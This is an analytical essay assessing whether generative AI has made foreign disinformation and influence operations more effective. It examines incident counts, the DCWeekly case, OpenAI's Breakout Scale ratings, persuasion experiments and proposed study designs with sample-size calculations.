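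Published counts also depend on what the people counting can detect and document. The EEAS recorded 505 incidents one year and 540 the next, but those figures may reflect its analysts' capacity as much as the number of incidents that took place. It also doesn't monitor every region or language. OpenAI's total would grow more slowly if operators moved most of their work to other companies' models or to models run on their own computers, even if they used AI as much as before.

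### What a comparable count would need

To measure a trend, investigators would have to keep the sample, the test and the definition the same, or know how much each had changed. They could begin with a written rule for choosing material, such as drawing 1,000 posts at random every three months from all accounts attributed to influence operations by a set date. Because platforms remove these accounts, investigators would need to update the list over time, which they could do by a fixed rule.

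With a random sample, investigators could also estimate how much chance might have affected the result. If 20 percent of 1,000 independently chosen posts were AI-made, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. It would be wider if many of the posts came from the same few operations. Investigators can't calculate such a margin for the EEAS's 27 percent because its incidents aren't a random sample. Taiwan's bureau could produce an estimate with a margin of error with little effort by checking 1,000 randomly chosen messages from its half a million and publishing separate figures for how many seemed to be false, coordinated or AI-made.

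The test should specify what counts as AI use (for example, text a model drafted but not text it only translated) and what evidence is enough. Investigators would then need to publish the test's error rates on similar material in the same languages. AI companies can't draw such a random sample, but they could report separate totals for influence operations, scams and hacking, along with how many investigators were looking for them.

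The EEAS could improve its existing comparison without collecting new data. It stores its incidents in a standard format, so analysts could mix the 505 from the previous report with the 540 from 2025, hide the dates where possible, and apply one definition of AI use to all of them. If they found AI in 100 of the older incidents instead of 41, and still in 147 of the newer ones, the rise would shrink from 259 to 47 percent. But they would have to repeat the error measurements each year, because a test that catches most text from 2024's models may miss much of the text from newer ones.

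## Whether AI has made operations more effective

Generative AI is making foreign disinformation "far more effective", Axios wrote in August 2025. In the same article Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, said operators could now develop and deliver material with a speed and efficiency never seen before. Nakasone was talking about production, and an operation can produce a great deal without influencing anyone. For AI to have made operations more effective in the way Axios suggests, four things have to be true:

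1. Operations use AI more than they used to.
2. AI lets them produce more material, or better material.
3. That material reaches more real people.
4. Reaching those people changes what they believe or do.

AI use has probably grown in the operations that the EU's diplomatic service follows, though the published counts measure it badly. Each of the other three premises has weaker evidence than the one before it.

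### What changed at DCWeekly

The most detailed evidence about output comes from DCWeekly, a fake American news site run by John Mark Dougan. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after its operators started using AI. The researchers downloaded nearly every post and analysed the 22,889 that appeared between April and November 2023, or about 94 a day. The BBC didn't expose the site until December, so publicity from that exposure can't explain the changes they found.

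Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied its stories word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and often replaced the source's name with its own. From that day, searches for its sentences found no matches, although the stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles elsewhere. One article published that day included a notice that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it, and that the article's views weren't necessarily those of Fox News. Elsewhere, the paper dates the heavy use of AI from about 23 September, but the three-day difference hardly affects a comparison of months.

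After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the rise. AI also seems to have helped choose the stories. In one leaked note, a model gave a Fox News article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency a score of 75 for importance.

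The evidence that the site covered a wider range of subjects is less convincing. Wack and colleagues used software that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each mixture. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0 and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost double but is an increase of 55 percent. This average measures how much a typical article mixed topics, rather than how many topics the site covered. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0 even though it covered all 28.

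A second test compared June with October by scoring how well articles fitted four descriptions. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that began on 7 October doesn't explain them. The site's subjects therefore changed, but the test doesn't show that it covered more of them. Its sources are better evidence of a wider range. A site that could only copy needed stories that were already in English and had the right slant. With AI, DCWeekly could use stories from Fox News and Russian state media, and have the model add the slant and translate where necessary.

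Wack and colleagues then surveyed 880 Americans to find out whether the articles had become less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, so that the change in topics wouldn't affect the result. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI-written ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants found the website about equally credible with either kind of article.

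After it began using AI, DCWeekly published more articles, and each was roughly as persuasive as before. That is a gain for the operators, because writers at RT and The Gateway Pundit had written the earlier articles.

A before-and-after study of one site also can't show how much of the extra output was due to AI. The operators may have hired people or changed their software at the same time, and the slowdown in the two months before suggests that something was already changing. Comparing the site with a similar one that didn't adopt AI would help separate these effects. If the similar site had grown 1.5-fold over the same months (an invented figure), AI could account for only a 1.6-fold increase at DCWeekly, since 2.4/1.5 = 1.6.

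The study has no data on how many people read DCWeekly. The site's best-known success was a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as "carefully crafted" and think the bulk content mainly served to make the site look real. Readers who saw the yacht story in a post may never have noticed that content.

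### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates how far operations spread on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before joining Meta and later OpenAI. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and in one community |
| 2 | It is on several platforms but doesn't break out, or it reaches several communities on one platform |
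| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

In May 2024, none of the operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind rated higher than 2, according to The Record. Its ratings for 2025 and 2026 include these:

| Operation | Date of rating | Category | Main reason |
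|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian network around the X account al-Sarira | Early 2025 | Low 2 | The account had 157 followers |
| STORM-2035 (Iran) | 2025 | 1 | Typical tweets had 150–350 views and no likes |
| "Stop News" (Russia) | October 2025 | 2, previously 3 | Its media partnerships were probably fictional |
| "Nine-emdash Line" (China) | October 2025 | 2 | Most posts had little or no engagement |
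| "Trolling Stone", the campaign for Konstantin Rudnev | February 2026 | Low 4 | Argentine regional news sites carried some articles |
| "No Bell", the articles about Africa (Russia) | February 2026 | Low 4 | African news sites carried some articles |
| "Fish Food", linked to Rybar (Russia) | February 2026 | High 3 | It spread widely on social media but not to the mainstream press |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | June 2026 | 1 | Most posts had little or no engagement |
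| International Burke Institute (Russia) | August 2026 | Low 3 | Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000–20,000 followers |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | October 2026 | 4 | About a dozen outlets carried its articles |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | October 2026 | 5 | A politician responded publicly |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the two October ratings as OpenAI's first for high-impact campaigns, although OpenAI had already put two operations in Category 4 in February. The highest published rating rose from 2 to 5 in less than two and a half years, which seems to support the claim that AI helps operations reach more people.

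But the scale measures where material spreads, so a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. "Fish Food" was rated 3, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers each, but it was rated 4 because some small news sites ran its articles. The scale also doesn't measure belief, since a politician who denounces a forgery can move it into a higher category even if it fooled no one.

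Ratings can change as investigators learn how the material reached the websites that carried it. OpenAI originally put "Stop News" in Category 3 because the operation appeared to have "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content without the sites' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI could not confirm how the articles reached the Argentine sites. If the operators used a similar method, that rating should also fall.

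Operators also fake the engagement that investigators count. In an operation called "Sneer Review", OpenAI found that one account would post a comment and others would reply, apparently to make it look popular. OpenAI also reported that in "Nine-emdash Line", the only replies often came from the operation's own accounts.

OpenAI also has an interest in these ratings, because a low one suggests that people who misuse its products achieve little. Nobody outside the company has the same evidence. But it did publish a rating of 5, which is some reason to believe it isn't simply playing the problem down.

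Of the cases in these reports, "Stop News" comes closest to testing whether more AI brings more reach. After the 2024 report, its operators added an AI-generated newsreader and began combining several companies' tools. By August 2025 the main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared or cited them. OpenAI and Meta had both disrupted the operation in the meantime, which may have kept it from building a larger audience with AI's help.

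### Planted articles and fake accounts

The operators of "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT for both the nearly 100 articles they placed and their batches of comments. Huo reported that NBC News found at least 21 of the articles on Middle East Monitor alone, under four invented names. Across the campaigns in its October report, OpenAI found that stories planted in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts. The campaigns used AI for both, so the difference in reach is probably due to where the text appeared.

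However, Johnson reports that the published Iranian articles often drew few comments or social media reactions. Such an article might still have thousands of readers, but the outlets would have to release their traffic figures for anyone to know.

AI may well have helped these articles get published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the DCWeekly study, told Huo that the text read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept it. He said an Iranian operation "would have struggled a lot more with that" a few years ago. This is the most plausible way for better text to increase reach, because editors decide what to publish and clumsy English gives them an easy reason to reject an article.

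Operators were already placing articles under invented names before ChatGPT existed. In July 2020 *The Daily Beast* reported that at least 19 fake writers had placed more than 90 opinion pieces, most about the Middle East and many critical of Iran, in 46 outlets. "Bogus Bylines" placed about as many articles, but in fewer outlets. The earlier network may have had fluent writers whom an Iranian contractor couldn't hire. If so, AI helps weaker operators catch up with stronger ones, which is a smaller change than making every operation more effective.

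"Dark Clark" has the highest rating in the table, but AI seems to have contributed little to the episode that earned it. The operators said they had sent Peruvian schools a fake email about Stepan Bandera. After a Polish news report about one school's event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The episode had this effect because the email went to the right schools and drew on an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

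AI more plausibly contributed to the operation's fake recordings, since ChatGPT wrote audio scripts for it. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, so officials evidently took the recording seriously. The denial doesn't show how many residents believed the recording, or whether a human-written script would have worked as well.

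The batch of tweets linked to Rybar provides a cleaner comparison, because ChatGPT wrote all of them in response to one prompt. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views, about 2,600 times as many as the least-viewed, which had 57. The account that posted the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers, about 700 times as many as the other account, which had 827. Follower counts can therefore account for most of the gap. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion, although six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed. The comparison shows that the account matters a great deal, but the text may matter too, and testing that would require human-written tweets, which the batch doesn't include.

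Volume didn't help much in the Chinese "cyber special operations" either. According to a user's own report, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, received over 300 shares or comments, and the unit had a strong incentive to make its work look good.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI could also make an operation more effective by persuading more of the people who already see its material. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 test of this using GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had ties to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the subject of each. One subject was the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the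 wall on the US–Mexico border. Each of the 8,221 American participants read articles on two subjects and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
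| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive of three such articles on each subject | 52.7% |

The last row overstates GPT-3's performance. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles by looking at participants' answers, and the best result of three will usually be partly due to luck, while the original propaganda included only one article per subject. Apart from that row, GPT-3 needed very little help to roughly match the human propagandists.

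The result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better than GPT-3. The experiment's conditions also made it easier for both kinds of propaganda to persuade people. A survey company recruited people to read a short article, and they answered questions about it immediately, without seeing any opposing arguments. In a real campaign, most people would scroll past the article, and some who read it would forget it within hours.

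Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested something closer to how fake accounts repeat a short message many times. They took copied posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one alleging fraud in the 2020 election and the other promoting a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. They had ChatGPT reword the posts, then showed 1,200 people the copied posts, the reworded ones or control posts.

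Neither version significantly raised belief in the campaigns' claims overall. The reworded posts did make people think that more of the public agreed with the false narrative, while the copied posts had no statistically significant effect on this. The estimated effects were 1.7 for the reworded posts and 1.2 for the copied ones on the same scale, a difference that could easily be chance, so the results don't show that rewording works better. Republicans who saw the reworded posts showed a larger increase in belief than Democrats did, but Dash and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

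Participants were also less willing to share copied posts than control posts, but rewording the copied posts seemed to prevent this. AI-text detectors also missed the reworded posts. Both results could help an operation distribute its posts. But the claims were old and highly politicised, and most participants disbelieved them, so the posts had little chance of persuading people. A false story about an unfamiliar subject might be more persuasive.

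In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds in conversation, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than agreement in a survey because they measure what people do. But participants in an experiment have already agreed to take part, whereas an influence operation must first find people who will talk to a stranger about politics, and then keep them talking.

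*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

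The covert version resembles an influence operation in one important way, because the users didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them. But the researchers had an advantage that most operations lack, since they controlled a chatbot that people were already using. Operators of fake accounts must compete for attention with everyone else online. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a government or company that could secretly change how a popular chatbot answers. It also tested only one policy, and a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue.

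The two results imply very different effects on national opinion. If an operation reaches 2 percent of voters, shifting their opinion by 21 points moves the national average by 0.42 points, while shifting it by 1 point moves the average by 0.02. An operation might achieve the larger effect only if it drew hundreds of thousands of people into full conversations. The network linked to the MEK has at least tried the method, using an AI agent to impersonate an activist in live chats.

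### Why cheaper production might matter anyway

AI could already have changed influence operations even if AI-written articles are no more persuasive than human ones. Goldstein and colleagues point out that AI saves propagandists time and money, which they can spend on fake accounts and websites that look credible. It also lets people write in languages they aren't fluent in. A campaign that was too expensive to run in a small country might now be worthwhile, and one person can do work that used to need a team.

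Cheap production also makes operations harder to stop. Within months of the BBC's report on DCWeekly, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities. If replacing a site costs almost nothing, exposing it achieves less. On this view, governments shouldn't wait for proof that operations have changed votes, because by then operators would have had years to learn what works.

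This is a good argument for watching the technology closely, but it shows only that operators have more capacity. How much this helps depends on what they were short of. If writing takes 20 percent of an operation's budget and AI makes it free, the money left for everything else rises by a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). If writing takes 60 percent, that money grows to 2.5 times the original amount.

According to the leaked Politology papers, placing articles often cost more than $300,000 a month, roughly 40 percent of the budget, and AI does not lower the price editors charge. Other operations rely less on paid placement, so the saving from AI will vary.

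Several operators seem to think that their main problem is finding an audience. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States, which let the operators benefit from the influencer's following. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes another operation, probably from China, that got Latin American news sites to publish its Spanish-language articles. The Burke Institute used famous names, and OpenAI thought the apparent authority this gave it was more significant than the audience it had reached.

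AI can help with some of this, for example by writing to editors or keeping a persona consistent for months. It is much less clear that AI can win an audience's trust, which usually goes to a person or outlet the audience has known for some time. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

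### Successes that nobody has noticed

OpenAI caught every operation in the ratings table. If skilled operators are better at both persuading people and avoiding detection, the published cases will make AI-assisted operations look less successful than they are.

The success rate among detected operations can be lower or higher than the true rate. Suppose 100 operations use AI and 10 succeed. If investigators catch half of the 90 failures but only one of the successes, they will see one success in 46 cases, or about 2 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. But journalists and fact-checkers are more likely to take an interest in a story that millions of people see than in one that few people see. If investigators catch eight of the ten successes and the same 45 failures, they will see eight successes in 53 cases, or about 15 percent.

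"Dark Clark" supports the idea that successful operations go unnoticed. The response in Poland came months before OpenAI's report, and Russia's role came to light only because the operators had described their work to ChatGPT. A more careful team might have achieved the same result without being identified. The case gives less support to the idea that AI makes operations succeed, because here the use of AI mostly exposed the operators.

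Without further evidence, the possibility that successful operations went undetected is little reason to think AI has or hasn't made operations more effective. Undetected operations that used no AI could have done even better. One way to check is through leaks, which can reveal operations that investigators missed. If a contractor's files listed 40 campaigns, researchers could find out how many were already public, and compare the ones that spread widely with the ones that didn't. They would have to measure the spread themselves, since contractors exaggerate.

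### Designing a better test

To find out whether text or distribution matters more, researchers would need to vary them separately. They could recruit volunteers who agree to use a realistic social media feed for several weeks, knowing that some posts are part of an experiment. Each volunteer would be randomly assigned to see one kind of post:

| | From an unknown account | From an account the volunteer already trusts |
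|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Group A | Group B |
| AI wrote it | Group C | Group D |

If AI text is more persuasive, opinions should move more in group C than in group A, and more in D than in B. If a lack of trust is what limits operations, the larger differences will be between A and B and between C and D. The comparison could also show that the two factors interact, for example if AI text helps only when an unknown account posts it. Researchers should tell the volunteers afterwards which claims were false.

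This design would still not test the argument about cost, because it compares individual posts. Researchers could test that argument by giving two teams the same money and time to win support for a harmless proposal, and letting only one of them use AI. If the AI team produced 2.4 times as many posts but changed no more minds, the extra output would have been worth little. If it changed more minds with posts that were individually no more persuasive, the people who worry about cheap production would be right.

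Experiments can't fully reproduce a real campaign, so researchers would also need data from platforms. Operations adopt AI at different times (DCWeekly did in September 2023), so researchers could compare each one's genuine audience before and after it switched, using operations that hadn't yet switched as the control group. Platforms could exclude views and replies that came from the operators' own accounts, which outsiders usually can't do.

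Measuring belief would remain the hardest part because the effects may be tiny. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the difference to be detected, and 7.84 is the standard value for an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a difference of 21 percentage points (d = 0.21) takes about 90 people per group, while detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 39,000. Asking the same people before and after would reduce these numbers considerably, but a small survey that found no effect would still provide little evidence about whether an operation had moved opinion by a point.
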